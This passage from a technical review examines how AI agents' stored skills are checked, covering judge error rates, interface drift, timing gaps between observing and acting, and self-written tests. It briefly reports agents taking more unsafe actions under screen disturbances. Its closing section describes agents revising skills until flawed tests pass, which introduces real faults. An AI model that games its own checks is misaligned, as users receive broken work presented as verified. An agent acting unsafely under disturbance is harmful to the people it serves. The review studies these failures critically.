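Switching the two older judges to GPT-5.2 reduced their false passes but increased their false fails. For WebJudge, the sum of the two rates rose on both sets. Rosset and colleagues' Universal Verifier, also running on GPT-5.2, had a lower sum than either judge. It first writes a list of success criteria without seeing the run. Then it scores every screenshot for relevance to each criterion and examines the most relevant ones, along with the full list of actions and the agent's final answer. This makes it less likely to miss a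 brief error message in the middle of a long run.

The second set is the fairer test because Rosset and colleagues developed their verifier on the first. Even there, the human labels are imperfect. Annotators changed 16.6% of their verdicts after seeing the verifier's reasoning, nearly always from success to failure. They also worked from recordings, so they, like the verifier, couldn't see a failure that left no trace in the recording, and the measured false-pass rate wouldn't include it.

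Even a low false-pass rate can leave many faulty skills in a library. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* gives the probability of a false acceptance as Pr(W) × Pr(V | W), where W means that the work is wrong and V that the verifier accepts it. Suppose the Universal Verifier's error rates on the second set also applied to candidate skills, with one run per skill. If half of the candidates were wrong, the verifier would wrongly accept 4% of all candidates and correctly accept 34.5%, so about 10% of the admitted skills would be faulty. If 80% of the candidates were wrong, about 32% of the admitted skills would be faulty. The library's quality therefore depends on the agent that writes the skills as well as on the verifier.

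A check is worth testing separately on near misses, because faulty skills often produce them after the agent has fixed the more obvious errors. *AgentSynth* (2025) created near misses by slightly altering the results of successful runs, for example by saving a file under an almost correct name. Its model judge wrongly passed 12% of them and correctly accepted 94% of the results with harmless changes.

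More opinions help only if they rest on different evidence. A second model that just checks whether `march.pdf` exists repeats the skill's mistake, but it could find the error by comparing the PDF with the spreadsheet. In *VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.8 attempted professional office tasks ten times each. When all ten attempts agreed on a value, that value was still wrong 34% of the time. A verifier with access to the source files did better than judges that saw only the attempts, and instructions on what to look for improved it further.

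### What the command line makes possible

In one respect, an operating system is easier to check than Minecraft. Voyager's critic had only a short text summary, whereas a verifier on Linux can read any file its permissions allow, list the running programs and query most settings. FRIDAY's developers could have given its critic hashes and file contents as well as a directory listing. Many skills that work on local files can therefore be checked more exactly than Voyager's could. Consistent with this, Dong and colleagues' audit found no wrong verdicts among 24 failed runs on WorkArena, whose scripts read specific fields in business records, although a sample that small could easily miss an error rate of several percent.

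Bradway, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2026), in *unix-ctf*, used this advantage to build a library of 155 shell techniques. Each technique hides a random string, called a flag, somewhere on a Linux system and then recovers it. One stores the flag in an extended attribute, a piece of metadata attached to a file that ordinary file listings don't show. Bradway and colleagues use the techniques to train other agents, which have to find the hidden flags. The admission procedure has five stages:

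1. Exploration. Claude Opus 4.7 hides a flag in a fresh container, an isolated Linux environment, and proposes a command for recovering it.
2. Mechanical verification. A search of the disk must not find the flag in plain text, and the recovery command must print the flag and return exit code zero.
3. Synthesis. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rewrites the commands as two reusable scripts, one for hiding and one for recovery. Both take a target directory as a parameter, and the hiding script also takes the flag.
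4. Portability validation. Both scripts run again in a new directory with a new flag, and the result must pass the same checks.
5. Removal of duplicates. A program compares the scripts and merges those that are very similar.

Of 750 attempts, about 700 passed the mechanical verification and 656 passed the portability test. Removing duplicates left 441 variants of the 155 techniques. The success rate was high partly because Bradway and colleagues supplied a working container and asked the model only for the hiding and recovery commands. When they reproduced an earlier method in which the model built the whole environment, only 17.5% of 120 attempts passed.

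The new flag in stage 4 deals with the problem of leftovers. A recovery script with the old flag written into it would pass the first check but print the wrong string on the second. Guessing the new flag is practically impossible, so a correct answer shows that the script recovered it.

The check is exact because the desired result is a single known string, which few office tasks have, but it tests very little beyond that result. For example, one pair of scripts that Bradway and colleagues print ignores the directory it is given and uses a fixed location in shared memory. The pair still works because both scripts use the same location, and the technique is meant to hide the flag in memory. But if two copies ran in one container, the second would overwrite the first copy's flag, and testing one copy at a time wouldn't reveal this. "Portable" also means only that the scripts work with a new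 directory and flag, which is weaker evidence than a test on another version of Linux.

The same idea could improve the test of `export_and_archive`. Before the run, a tester writes a different random string into each of the twelve practice spreadsheets, then records each file's hash. Afterwards, each PDF must contain the string from its own spreadsheet, and each archived original must match its recorded hash. An old `march.pdf` can't contain the new string, and the altered `june.xlsx` has the wrong hash, so the bad run fails both checks. The tester still has to decide which other files on the computer to check.

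## Why does the same skill succeed on one run and fail on the next?

A test with fresh random strings can show that a skill worked in one state of one computer. Expecting the same result on the next run assumes that the skill is deterministic. Jiang and colleagues call determinism the key advantage of code skills. They write that a code skill produces the same outputs given the same inputs, so developers can test it like other software. They also write that code skills break when interfaces or conditions change. Both statements can be true only if the interface and the conditions count as inputs.

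The result of a run depends on the skill's arguments, the complete state of the computer when the skill starts, and outside events during the run, such as a notification or a slow network reply. For most programs, the result is the same whenever all three are the same. The caller, however, chooses only the arguments. Restoring a snapshot of a virtual machine also fixes most of the starting state, but it doesn't control when the network replies.

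Suppose a version of `export_and_archive` opens each spreadsheet in the office application and clicks through the export menu. A user runs it on Monday and Tuesday with the same two folders. On Tuesday the application opens in a smaller window with a different menu layout, so the click that selected "Export" on Monday selects "Print". The skill fails because the starting state s₀ has changed, even though the program and its arguments are the same.

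### What each way of finding a control survives

A program can click a button at stored coordinates, such as 412 pixels from the left and 230 from the top. It can also search the screen for a stored picture of the button, or look the button up by name or identifier in the accessibility tree or a web page's structure. Sometimes it can avoid the button by calling the application's programming interface or running a command. The entries in the table follow from how each method finds its target.

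| Change | Stored coordinates | Image match | Accessibility identifier | Application interface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Window in a different place | Misses | Works | Works | Works |
| Smaller window | Misses if the layout shifts | Works if the button is still visible | Usually works | Works |
| Different display scaling | Misses | Usually fails, because the button has a different size | Works | Works |
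| Control moved | Misses | Works | Works if the identifier is the same | Works |
| Control renamed | Works | Fails if the picture includes the label | Works with an internal identifier, fails with the visible label | Works |
| Different display language | May miss, because longer labels shift the layout | Fails if the picture includes text | Works with an internal identifier, fails with the visible label | Usually works, though date and number formats may differ |
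| Unexpected dialog | May click the dialog | Finds nothing if the dialog covers the button | May find the button but be unable to press it | Works unless the application is waiting for an answer |
| Slow loading | Clicks too early | Can wait for the button | Can wait for the button | Can usually wait for the call to finish |
| Focus on another window | Typed text goes to the wrong place | Typed text goes to the wrong place | Can often fill in the field directly | Works |
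| Software update | Misses if the layout changed | Fails if the appearance changed | Fails if the identifier changed | Fails if the interface changed |

Most of these changes don't affect the application interface because it doesn't depend on the screen, but updates can still affect it. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) lists changes to outside services' interfaces and response formats, which can come without warning, as one source of drift.

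Methods for locating a control also differ in whether the agent can tell that they failed. If an identifier no longer exists, the lookup returns an error, and the agent can try something else. A click at stored coordinates lands on whatever is there, so the program may press the wrong button and carry on.

Jiang and colleagues expect a web skill to last longer if it stores an intention, such as "fill in the departure field", rather than the field's identifier. But the program then needs a model to find the field on the current screen, and the model can make mistakes. According to *GUI-Perturbed* (2026), models that locate controls rely more on shape, position and colour than on what a control does. Everyday changes such as browser zoom, larger fonts or dark mode could therefore mislead them. *DiMo-GUI* (2025) reports that these models also become significantly less accurate as screen resolution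 increases.

### How much ordinary disturbances matter

*RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents on 207 web and phone tasks, with and without disturbances such as pop-ups and delayed loading. Each agent attempted each task three times under each condition, and a task counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. The disturbances lowered every agent's success rate, with relative drops ranging from 13.8% to 78.6%.

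Timing disturbances reduced success the most, by 35.3% in relative terms. Misleading or ambiguous content reduced it by 26.7%, changes in how the interface responded to actions by 23.1%, and changes in appearance by 16.0%. A developer who tests a skill only on different screen sizes and colour schemes would therefore miss the more damaging problems. An incoming phone call reduced success to zero, but this result is based on few tasks, because the 35 phone tasks were split among seven kinds of disturbance.

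Some disturbances led to harmful actions as well as failures. Anthropic's computer-use agent avoided the unsafe actions on the researchers' list in 98.6% of runs without these disturbances and in 78.6% of runs with them.

When the interface's appearance changed, agents that clicked at coordinates often did better than agents that selected elements from the page's structure. This seems to contradict the table above, but the agents that used coordinates chose new ones from each screenshot, whereas a stored program may reuse the ones it was written with. The seven agents also differed in many other ways, and Wu and colleagues treat the pattern as exploratory.

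Even when an agent completed a task both with and without disturbances, it took quite different steps. The number of edits needed to turn one list of steps into the other averaged 81% of the length of the undisturbed run. Systems such as PreAct turn one successful run into a program, so the program contains whatever route the agent took that time, including any detour around a pop-up that may never appear again.

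Wu and colleagues' benchmark is mainly in English, so it provides little evidence about language settings. It also doesn't cover software updates. Two other projects isolate the effect of updates by keeping the tasks the same across versions. *A Decade in a Day* (2026) does this for six desktop applications, including LibreOffice Writer, Blender and FreeCAD. Its scripts check the saved file instead of the interface, so the same check can work for an old release and a new one. *SKILL.nb* (2026) uses GitLab's official procedure to upgrade GitLab, a web application for managing software projects, from version 15.7 to 16.11 and 18.9. The task data stay the same, so a new failure is likely to come from the upgrade.

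Two people with the same version of an application can also see different screens, because their records and history affect what it displays. A skill that passed on an empty test account may therefore fail for someone whose account contains ten years of files. *Can Agents Work for Everyone?* (2026) notes that robustness studies have mostly ignored these lasting differences between users in favour of artificial or temporary changes.

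### The gap between looking and acting

The screen can also change after the agent looks at it but before the agent acts. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu et al., 2026) gives an example from the Forbes home page. The agent decides to click part of the page, an advertisement loads over it, and the click opens the advertisement.

Let t_c be the time when the agent captures the screen and t_u the time when the computer receives the action. The state is s_c at the first time and s_u at the second. Bind(a, s) is the element or value that action a refers to in state s. The action goes wrong if

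Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u).

In the Forbes example, a is a click at a fixed point. Bind(a, s_c) is the intended target on the page, and Bind(a, s_u) is the advertisement. The state can change without causing this error, for example if the advertisement appears elsewhere on the page.

For a stored program, t_c depends on when the program located its target. If it uses recorded coordinates, the last look was when someone wrote the program, perhaps months earlier. If it looks up a button in the accessibility tree and presses it immediately, the gap is usually a fraction of a second. If it sends a screenshot to a vision model first, the gap includes the model's response time.

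Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, measured that delay for an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 on ten OSWorld tasks. It averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23 seconds. Ten tasks with one model give only a rough figure, but it is similar to Jiang, Liu and colleagues' estimate of 5 to 15 seconds for one step of model reasoning.

The longer the gap, the more likely a relevant change is to occur during it. If such changes occur at random, once a minute on average, the probability of at least one during a gap of Δ seconds is 1 − e^(−Δ/60). For a gap of 6.5 seconds, that is about 10% per action and 89% over 20 actions. For a gap of 0.13 seconds, it is about 0.2% and 4%. These figures are only an illustration, because real changes tend to cluster, for example just after a page opens.

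Jiang, Liu and colleagues tested ten open-source agents on nine constructed web pages and five real websites where something changed between the agent's observation of the page and its action. When a control moved or something covered it, the seven agents that clicked at coordinates failed, while the three that selected elements by identifier did not. Midscene, one of the seven, failed even though it could read the page's structure, because it still clicked at coordinates.

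All ten agents failed when the control stayed in place but the information around it changed. In one task, the agent was supposed to buy a ticket only if the price was at most $600. The page showed $500 when the agent checked and $700 when it clicked "Buy". The identifier still led to the right button, but the agent should no longer have clicked it. The agents also failed when something expired, such as a one-time login code.

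### Checking again before acting

Both studies propose checking again just before the action. Jiang, Liu and colleagues' program monitors a web page while the agent chooses its next action and records changes to its structure, its text and the size of its elements. If anything relevant has changed by the time the agent is ready to act, the program cancels the action and alerts the user. The check adds less than 0.05 seconds per step and leaves about 0.13 seconds in which a change can still go unnoticed.

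In tests with one agent on the same 14 cases, run ten times each, the program prevented every wrong action. Instructing the agent to watch for changes made no measurable difference. But preventing a wrong action doesn't complete the task. A news site that keeps refreshing its advertisements can trigger the check repeatedly, even if none of the changes affects what the agent is about to click.

Xu's check works on the whole desktop. Just before a click, it takes a new screenshot and compares a 160-by-160-pixel square around the target with the earlier screenshot. It then compares the rest of the screen and looks for new windows with titles such as "warning". The check takes less than 0.1 seconds. In 180 trials where the screen visibly changed between the earlier screenshot and the click, it stopped every click. It missed 44 of 45 changes that had no visible effect, and detected the other only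 because of an unrelated animation in the browser.

The check stopped none of the 30 runs in which Xu made no change, but those ran on a quiet desktop. It cancels a click if more than 0.2% of the pixels outside the square have changed noticeably. On a 1920 by 1080 screen, that is an area of about 64 by 64 pixels, so a video or chat window could stop the agent repeatedly.

An agent can correct an action's target instead of cancelling the action. In *One Step, Four Clocks*, Chen and Wang (2026) compared three responses to a change that occurs while a model is deciding where to click or what to type. The agent could keep its original action, run the model again on a new screenshot, or keep the intended action and update only its position or text. The table shows the number of successes in 100 trials with Qwen3.8-27B, a model small enough to run on the researchers' own machine.

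| Change during the delay | Keep the action | Run the model again | Update the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| A balloon moves at 2 pixels per second | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| A balloon moves at 4 pixels per second | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| A balloon jumps once, then stays still | 0 | 99 | 100 |
| A login code changes once | 0 | 98 | 100 |
| A banner pushes a button to a new position | 0 | Not reported | 100 |

Running the model again added as much as 6.1 seconds, which gave the balloon time to move out of reach. An update took about a millisecond, but Chen and Wang wrote a separate update method for each of these simple tasks. This kind of update also can't help when the agent needs to take a different action. In another task, for example, a trading signal reversed while the model was running, and the agent had to reconsider whether to buy or sell.

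Chen and Wang also separate four ways in which timing can cause a failure, because each needs a different remedy:

- The agent never sees a message that appears and disappears between two screenshots. It needs to observe the screen more often.
- The agent acts on an old screenshot although a newer one is available. It needs to update its decision.
- The target changes after the agent has committed to an action. A faster way of delivering the action would help.
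- The action arrives after its deadline. The agent needs to decide faster.

A stored skill can avoid many of these failures by finding its target right before acting on it. For example, it can store the identifier of the "Export" button and look up the button's position just before each click. It should also check any condition the action depends on, such as the price of the ticket.

Skills that work directly with files also have a gap between checking and acting, though usually a much shorter one. Suppose `export_and_archive` checks that the archive has no file called `june.xlsx` and then moves the new one there. If a synchronisation program creates a file with that name in between, the move could overwrite it. Operating systems can prevent this by combining the check and the move into one operation that fails if the name is already taken. Browsers don't offer a general equivalent for clicks.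 Jiang, Liu and colleagues suggest letting agents submit an action with a precondition, so that the browser carries out the action only if the precondition still holds.

### How CUA-Skill handles variation

CUA-Skill, Microsoft's library of Windows skills, has several features designed for a changing interface. Chen and colleagues define a skill by its application, the user's intention, its arguments and an execution graph of possible action sequences.

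The arguments are typed, so each value must come from a declared domain. For a menu, the agent can read the available options from the screen. This prevents the agent from asking for a menu option that doesn't exist, but not from choosing the wrong one. One Excel skill takes a cell and a formula, such as F7 and AVERAGE(C7:E7). F8 is also a valid cell, so if the agent passes F8 by mistake, the skill runs correctly but puts the average in the wrong place.

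The execution graph has a node for each stage of the skill and an edge for each action from one stage to another. An edge can have a guard, a condition the current screen must meet before the agent takes that edge. For example, a guarded branch can handle a dialog that appears only sometimes. Most graphs have one main path and a few guarded branches, so they can handle variations that their authors expected.

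If several branches are valid, CUA-Skill chooses one at random unless its developers have given some branches more weight. The same arguments on the same screen can therefore lead to different actions. A single successful test may leave an equally likely branch untried.

Many of the skills use keyboard shortcuts, which don't require the agent to find anything on the screen. The skill for creating a folder in File Explorer presses Ctrl+L to select the address bar, types the location and presses Enter. It then presses Ctrl+Shift+N, types the folder's name and presses Enter again. This works in any window size, but if another window takes the focus halfway through, the remaining keystrokes go to that window. When a skill has to click, a vision model finds the target on the current screen, so the skill doesn't depend on old coordinates.

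If no stored skill fits, the agent can fall back on 29 basic actions, such as a single click or keystroke. It also records the skills that failed during the task to help it avoid repeating them.

Chen and colleagues first tested the skills without asking the agent to choose among them. They generated about 200,000 tasks by combining skills and filling in their arguments automatically, then ran about 1,000 of them on a virtual machine. GPT-5 judged the results, and people also screened them. The success rate was 76.4%, as mentioned in the first section.

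The researchers attribute the differences between applications partly to stable layouts and good keyboard control. The number of actions doesn't explain the differences, because the Excel skills, which did best, averaged 4.4 actions, while those for Amazon's website, which did worst, averaged 2.4.

It isn't clear whether 76.4% is the success rate of individual skills or of the generated tasks, which can combine several skills (one Excel example uses four). If a typical task used four skills and their failures were independent, a 76.4% success rate per task would mean about 93% per skill. The first section's estimate that a chain of five skills would succeed 26% of the time would then be much too low.

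The paper also gives two totals for the number of skills, 452 in the text and 478 in a table. The difference is 26, and YouTube and VLC are each listed with 26 skills, so the lower total may leave out one of them.

Chen and colleagues report that the 76.4% success rate is 3.6 times that of OpenAI's Operator, an earlier computer-use agent, on the same generated tasks. But CUA-Skill already had the right skills and arguments for each task. Operator presumably had to work out what to do from the instruction, so the comparison doesn't show how much better CUA-Skill is as an agent.

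### Why Excel fell from 100% to 25%

WindowsAgentArena is a fairer test because the agent starts with only an instruction. It has to find a suitable skill, fill in the arguments, run it and decide what to do next. On its 153 tasks, GPT-5 succeeded 34.6% of the time without the skills and 50.3% with them, a gain of about 24 tasks. The success rate rose from 19.6% to 28.1% for GPT-4o, and from 6.5% to 11.8% for Qwen3-VL-32B, a smaller open model.

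The library therefore helped all three models, but CUA-Skill's advantage over other good agents was smaller. Agent S3, which also used GPT-5, solved 49.0% of the tasks without the library, although it was allowed 50 steps instead of CUA-Skill's 30. When the best of three attempts at each task was counted, CUA-Skill solved 57.5% and Agent S3 solved 56.6%. People solved 74.5%.

The results for individual applications differ sharply from those in the first test.

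| Application | Generated tasks, with skills and arguments supplied | WindowsAgentArena, with the agent choosing them |
|---|---|---|
| Excel | 100% | 25% (6 of 24) |
| Word | 70% | 39% (7 of 18) |
| VS Code | 73% | 42% (10 of 24) |
| VLC | 60% | 52% (11 of 21) |
| Clock | 75% | 100% (4 of 4) |
| Windows Settings | 75% | 100% (5 of 5) |

Four or five tasks are too few for a reliable success rate, but Clock and Settings show that an agent can succeed more often than its skills do if it recovers from their failures or doesn't need the faulty ones. In Excel, the stored programs worked every time in the first test, but the agent still failed 18 of 24 tasks.

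A run may fail because the agent's search misses the correct skill or because the agent picks another one. The agent may also choose the right skill but give it the wrong arguments. A spreadsheet task, for example, may depend on exactly the right cell, range and formula.

Small error rates in these choices add up over a long task. The agent used skills 163 times across the 24 Excel tasks, an average of almost seven times per task. Suppose it picked the right skill 90% of the time and then the right arguments 90% of the time. If these errors were independent and it never recovered from one, it would get through seven uses without an error only about 23% of the time (0.81⁷), even if every program worked perfectly.

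A comparison of GPT-5 at two reasoning settings supports this explanation. With the same library of stored programs, the agent solved 33.3% of all tasks when GPT-5 did minimal reasoning and 50.3% when it reasoned slightly more. The improvement must therefore have come from how the agent chose, configured or worked around the programs.

The library's coverage may also matter. It has only 18 skills for Excel, compared with 42 for Word and 45 for PowerPoint, and the agent used nine different skills across all the Excel tasks. For anything the library doesn't cover, the agent has to use individual clicks and keystrokes. The generated tasks, by contrast, were built from the library's skills, so they could not require a skill it lacked.

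The benchmark tasks may also be harder. Chen and colleagues attribute the weaker results for documents and spreadsheets to interfaces with many controls close together. Any false passes by GPT-5 in the first test would have made the gap look larger than it was.

Chen and colleagues mention retrieval, ranking and arguments as possible sources of failure but don't report how many failures each caused. They could find out by repeating the 24 Excel tasks with the correct skills supplied, and then with the correct arguments as well. Any remaining failures would suggest faults in the programs themselves or gaps in the library.

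## How much testing is enough, and can the agent write the tests itself?

A skill that works half the time passes one run 50% of the time, three in a row 12.5% of the time, and five in a row about 3% of the time. These figures, like the rest of the arithmetic here, assume that the runs are independent (one result doesn't make another more likely) and representative (each condition comes up about as often as in real use). Real tests often break both assumptions.

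Retries make a short test even weaker. Voyager, the Minecraft agent, had up to four rounds to produce a function that its critic would pass. If a function works half the time and rewriting doesn't improve it, it has a 94% chance of passing at least one of four rounds (1 − 0.5⁴).

### How many successes in a row

Suppose a skill has succeeded in all n of its test runs. If its true failure rate is q, the probability of that record is (1 − q)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of q at which this probability equals 5%:

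q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is about 2.996. The approximation is close once n reaches about 30. After 59 straight successes, the bound is just under 5%, which is enough to claim 95% reliability.

| Reliability to be shown | Straight successes needed | Chance that a 99% reliable skill manages it | Chance that a 99.9% reliable skill manages it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 75% | 97% |
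| 95% | 59 | 55% | 94% |
| 99% | 299 | 5% | 74% |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | Almost zero | 5% |

A skill that is exactly 95% reliable has a 5% chance of getting through 59 runs without a failure, so in practice a skill has to be much more reliable than that to pass. A tester willing to accept one failure needs 93 runs.

If each of ten steps succeeds 95% of the time, all ten succeed about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). For the whole chain to be 95% reliable, each step has to be about 99.5% reliable, and showing that takes 585 straight successes per step. Testing the finished chain takes far fewer runs, since 59 straight successes support the same claim, but the result applies only to that chain. If an agent combines the same skills in a new order, the new chain has to be tested from scratch.

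How practical 59 runs are depends on the skill. Running a ten-second file conversion 59 times takes about ten minutes. Testing a skill that sends email or orders goods requires a dummy account and a service that allows testing, and many testers will have neither.

### What repetition can't show

Repeating a test does nothing about a mistake that the verifier makes every time. Let r be the skill's true success rate, a the verifier's false-pass rate and b its false-fail rate. The share of runs that pass is then

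r(1 − b) + (1 − r)a.

Suppose `export_and_archive` damages a spreadsheet in one run out of five. If the verifier checks only file names, it passes every run, both damaged (a = 1) and good (b = 0). Fifty-nine straight passes would then show only that the skill reliably produces the right file names.

Repeating a run helps catch a judge's random errors, but not its systematic ones. The best judge of web runs in the earlier section on checking a run wrongly passed 8% of failed runs in the fairer of its two tests. If those errors were independent, a skill that always fails would pass two runs in a row only 0.6% of the time. But if the judge consistently misses one kind of failure, a skill that fails in that way will pass every time. The remedy is a second check that uses different evidence, such as comparing file contents.

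Repetition also says little about conditions that never came up. If a program is deterministic, 59 runs from the same snapshot on the same folder amount to a single run. Jiang and colleagues use "robustness" for reliability when the inputs and the environment vary, and a tester who wants to measure it has to vary them on purpose. For `export_and_archive`, that could mean:

- Inputs: an empty folder, a password-protected spreadsheet, or a folder with both `budget.xls` and `budget.xlsx`, which would both export to `budget.pdf`.
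- Starting states: PDFs left over from an earlier export, a file of the same name already in the archive, or a spreadsheet that is open with unsaved changes.
- Machines: another version of the office application, another display language, or an account with fewer permissions.

Four factors with three values each give 81 combinations to test. Many bugs need only one or two conditions to appear, so software testers often settle for covering every pair of values, which takes only nine runs here. This approach can miss bugs that need three conditions at once.

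Testers need both difficult runs and representative ones. Nine difficult runs are a good way to find faults, but they don't support a reliability figure, because the 3/n rule needs a sample that resembles real use. A representative sample can miss rare faults. If 2% of real folders contain a locked file and the skill always fails on those, there is a 30% chance that 59 representative runs will include no such folder.

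### Agents that test their own skills

Jiang and colleagues point out that having people evaluate agents' skills doesn't scale. The obvious alternative is for the agent to write the tests itself.

Two systems from 2025 did this for websites. *SkillWeaver* (Zheng, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that explores a site, proposes skills, practises them, writes the successful ones as functions and then tests those functions. A language model makes up suitable values for any parameters, and a model also judges whether the run succeeded.

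*Inducing Programmatic Skills for Agentic Tasks* (Wang, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent Skill Induction, which starts from a task the agent has just completed. A model turns parts of that run into functions and rewrites the run to call them. The agent then tries the task again with the rewritten steps. The functions enter the library if a model judges the task solved, the second attempt used at least one new function, and every call to a new function changed the environment. The last condition is an easy way to catch functions that do nothing.

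Agent Skill Induction tests a function on the task it came from, so a pass is mostly evidence about that task. SkillWeaver tests functions with made-up values, which gives slightly broader evidence. In both systems, though, a model decides what counts as success, and it can make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the function.

### What happens without a test

*SkillsBench* (2026) gives some idea of how good agents' unfiltered skills are. Agents carry out 87 tasks in eight fields, working in a terminal inside a container. A script checks each task's output, and the agent passes only if every check succeeds. The skills use the Agent Skills format. In a sample of about 767,000 public skills, 60% contained only the instruction file, so results for skills of this kind are indirect evidence about stored programs.

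Skills that people had written or selected raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5% across 18 combinations of model and agent software. This 16.6-point gain is close to the 16.2 points in the earlier edition cited in the first section. Every combination improved, but performance fell on 13 of the 87 tasks. On those tasks, the skill tended to prescribe a needlessly heavy procedure, replace a better method the agent would otherwise have used, or direct the agent to a tool it couldn't debug.

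A skill can therefore work exactly as described and still make the agent perform worse than it would without the skill. *SkillsBench* detects this because it runs each task with and without the skill, whereas a test that runs only the skill can't.

For self-generated skills, one session read the task and wrote a skill without solving the task, and a fresh session then used the skill. Across the three combinations tested, these skills lowered the pass rate by 8.1 to 11.5 points compared with no skills. The earlier edition found a drop of only 1.3 points, but there the agent wrote and used its skills in a single session. *SkillsBench* cautions that the drop reflects more than poor content. The second session may have failed to pick up the skill, and in some runs it shared files with the first.

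### CoEvoSkills: tests that get harder

*CoEvoSkills* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) adds a testing loop to skills that an agent writes itself. One model session, the generator, writes a skill and uses it to do the task. A second session, the verifier, writes tests for the result. The verifier sees the task instructions, the input files and the output, but not the skill's code or the generator's reasoning, so it is less likely to repeat the generator's assumptions.

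1. If any of the verifier's tests fail, the tests stay fixed and the generator gets a diagnosis: which tests failed, the probable cause and a suggested repair.
2. Once all of them pass, the system runs the skill in a fresh environment against SkillsBench's real tests.
3. If the real tests fail, the generator learns only that they failed. The verifier has to write stricter tests without seeing the real ones, and the loop starts again.

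The system can consult the real tests up to five times per task and make up to 15 repairs. If no version passes, it keeps the one that scored best on the real tests.

With Claude Opus 4.6, the resulting skills reached a pass rate of 71.1% on 85 tasks, compared with 53.5% for skills written by people and 30.6% with no skills. Zhang and colleagues conclude that agents can create better skills than humans. The comparison favors the agents, because their skills were scored on the same tasks and real tests used to guide their development and select the best versions. As far as anyone reports, the people who wrote the other skills didn't get five tries at passing those tests. A fairer comparison would score both sets of skills on new tasks of the same type.

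Much of the improvement does seem to come from the verifier. When Zhang and colleagues removed it and left only the pass-or-fail signal from the real tests, the rate fell to 41.1%, about the same as the 42.4% the agent achieved with no skill and only the background documents that every run received. Both figures come from a single run per task. Ordinary users have no real tests, so the most useful experiment for them would have been to keep the self-written tests and remove the real ones.

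In one of the paper's cases, the real tests caught an error that the verifier's tests missed. The task was to find a planet's orbital period to five decimal places from a star's brightness. In the third round, the skill passed all 15 of the verifier's tests but only three of the four real ones. The verifier had accepted any period within 1% of its own estimate, while the real test required all five decimals to match. Two rounds later, the verifier wrongly reported an error because the skill's answer of 3.24156 days differed from its own estimate of 3.24158. The skill's answer was right because it came from a more realistic model of the planet's transit.

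Zhang and colleagues write that, without the failed real tests, the agent would have kept adjusting the wrong method indefinitely. The final skill then succeeded in all five new trials, which, by the formula above, is compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%.

### OpenSkill: no real tests at all

*OPENSKILL* (Yan, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that develops a skill without the real tests. It starts with only the task prompt and its files, then searches the web twice, once for knowledge to put into the skill and once for facts to test it against, such as the known number of rows in a public dataset. A separate model session turns these facts into test scripts. The agent revises the skill until it passes all of these scripts, up to a limit of three repair rounds. The real tests are used only to score the final result.

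On 84 SkillsBench tasks, again with Claude Opus 4.6, the pass rate was 43.6%, compared with 25.5% without skills and 44.5% with skills written by people. That is a strong result for a system that never received a real verdict. The 43.6% isn't comparable with the 71.1% for CoEvoSkills. The two studies, which share two authors, report different pass rates even for the same model without skills.

Yan and colleagues also compared the verdicts of the self-written tests with those of the real ones. They give percentages, which correspond to these numbers of tasks:

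| | Passed the real tests | Failed the real tests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the self-written tests | 33 | 25 | 58 |
| Failed the self-written tests | 8 | 18 | 26 |
| Total | 41 | 43 | 84 |

Of the 84 tasks, 58 (69.0%) passed the self-written tests, and 33 of those 58 (56.9%) also passed the real tests. Since 48.8% of all the tasks passed the real tests, a self-written pass raised the chance that a skill worked by only about eight percentage points.

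The false-pass rate is worse, at 58%. The self-written tests passed 25 of the 43 tasks that had actually failed. With only 43 failures, the 95% confidence interval is wide, roughly 43% to 72%. The false-fail rate was 20% (8 of 41), so the two error rates add up to about 78%, compared with 100% for a verifier whose verdicts were unrelated to the actual results.

Yan and colleagues read the same table more favourably. Because the link between the two verdicts is statistically significant (p = 0.035), they conclude that the self-written tests track the true outcomes closely enough to "gate skill generation on their own". But a significant link shows only that the tests carry some information, and 43% of the skills in a library that admitted them on this evidence would be faulty.

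They found three kinds of false pass among the 25. Twelve were near misses, which passed 81% of the real tests on average. Eleven were partly correct, passing 52% on average, typically because the output had the right format but wrong numbers. Two were entirely wrong, one in a search for similar chemicals and the other in translating code. Yan and colleagues argue that the verifier was right to see the near misses as largely correct. That is reasonable for judging whether a skill is improving, but less reassuring for deciding whether to admit it, because a largely correct skill could archive eleven spreadsheets and damage the twelfth.

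The eight false fails had simpler causes. In three, the skill failed one or two overly strict tests. In the other five, the testing itself broke down, mostly on tasks such as security patches that didn't suit the test framework.

Coverage also counts in favour of the self-written tests. In a sample of 15 tasks, they addressed 120 of the 135 purposes behind the real tests (88.9%), according to Claude Opus 4.6, which had also written them. This coverage is consistent with the many false passes for two reasons. A test can have the right purpose but the wrong threshold, like the 1% tolerance in the planet example. A skill also has to pass every real test, and the sampled tasks had nine each on average. If gaps occur at random, the self-written tests cover all nine purposes only about 35% of the time (0.889⁹).

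It's also unclear what counted as a real pass. Yan and colleagues define it as passing every real test in all five runs of each task. But if 48.8% of the skills had done that, the average pass rate would have been at least 48.8%, and it was 43.6%. Perhaps one successful run was enough, or the table comes from a different set of runs. If one run was enough, some of the 33 skills in the top left corner are unreliable as well.

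### When the skill learns the test

A skill overfits to its tests when revisions make it better at passing them without making it better at the task. This can happen without any dishonesty if a test is wrong and the agent keeps repairing the skill until the test passes. Suppose a self-written test for `export_and_archive` requires each archived spreadsheet to have today's modification date, to confirm that the skill moved it today. A correct skill fails because moving a file normally doesn't change that date. The agent might then "repair" the skill by opening and re-saving every original before moving it. All the tests now pass, but the skill has gained the fault that made `june.xlsx` lose its chart.

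More rounds of repair give more chances for this. Yan and colleagues varied the maximum number of rounds on SocialMaze, a benchmark of social reasoning problems such as working out which player is a spy. The average score was 81.6% without any skill, 82.7% with a limit of three rounds, 79.9% with five and 78.0% with ten. A limit of three therefore gained about one point over having no skill, while limits of five and ten lowered the score.

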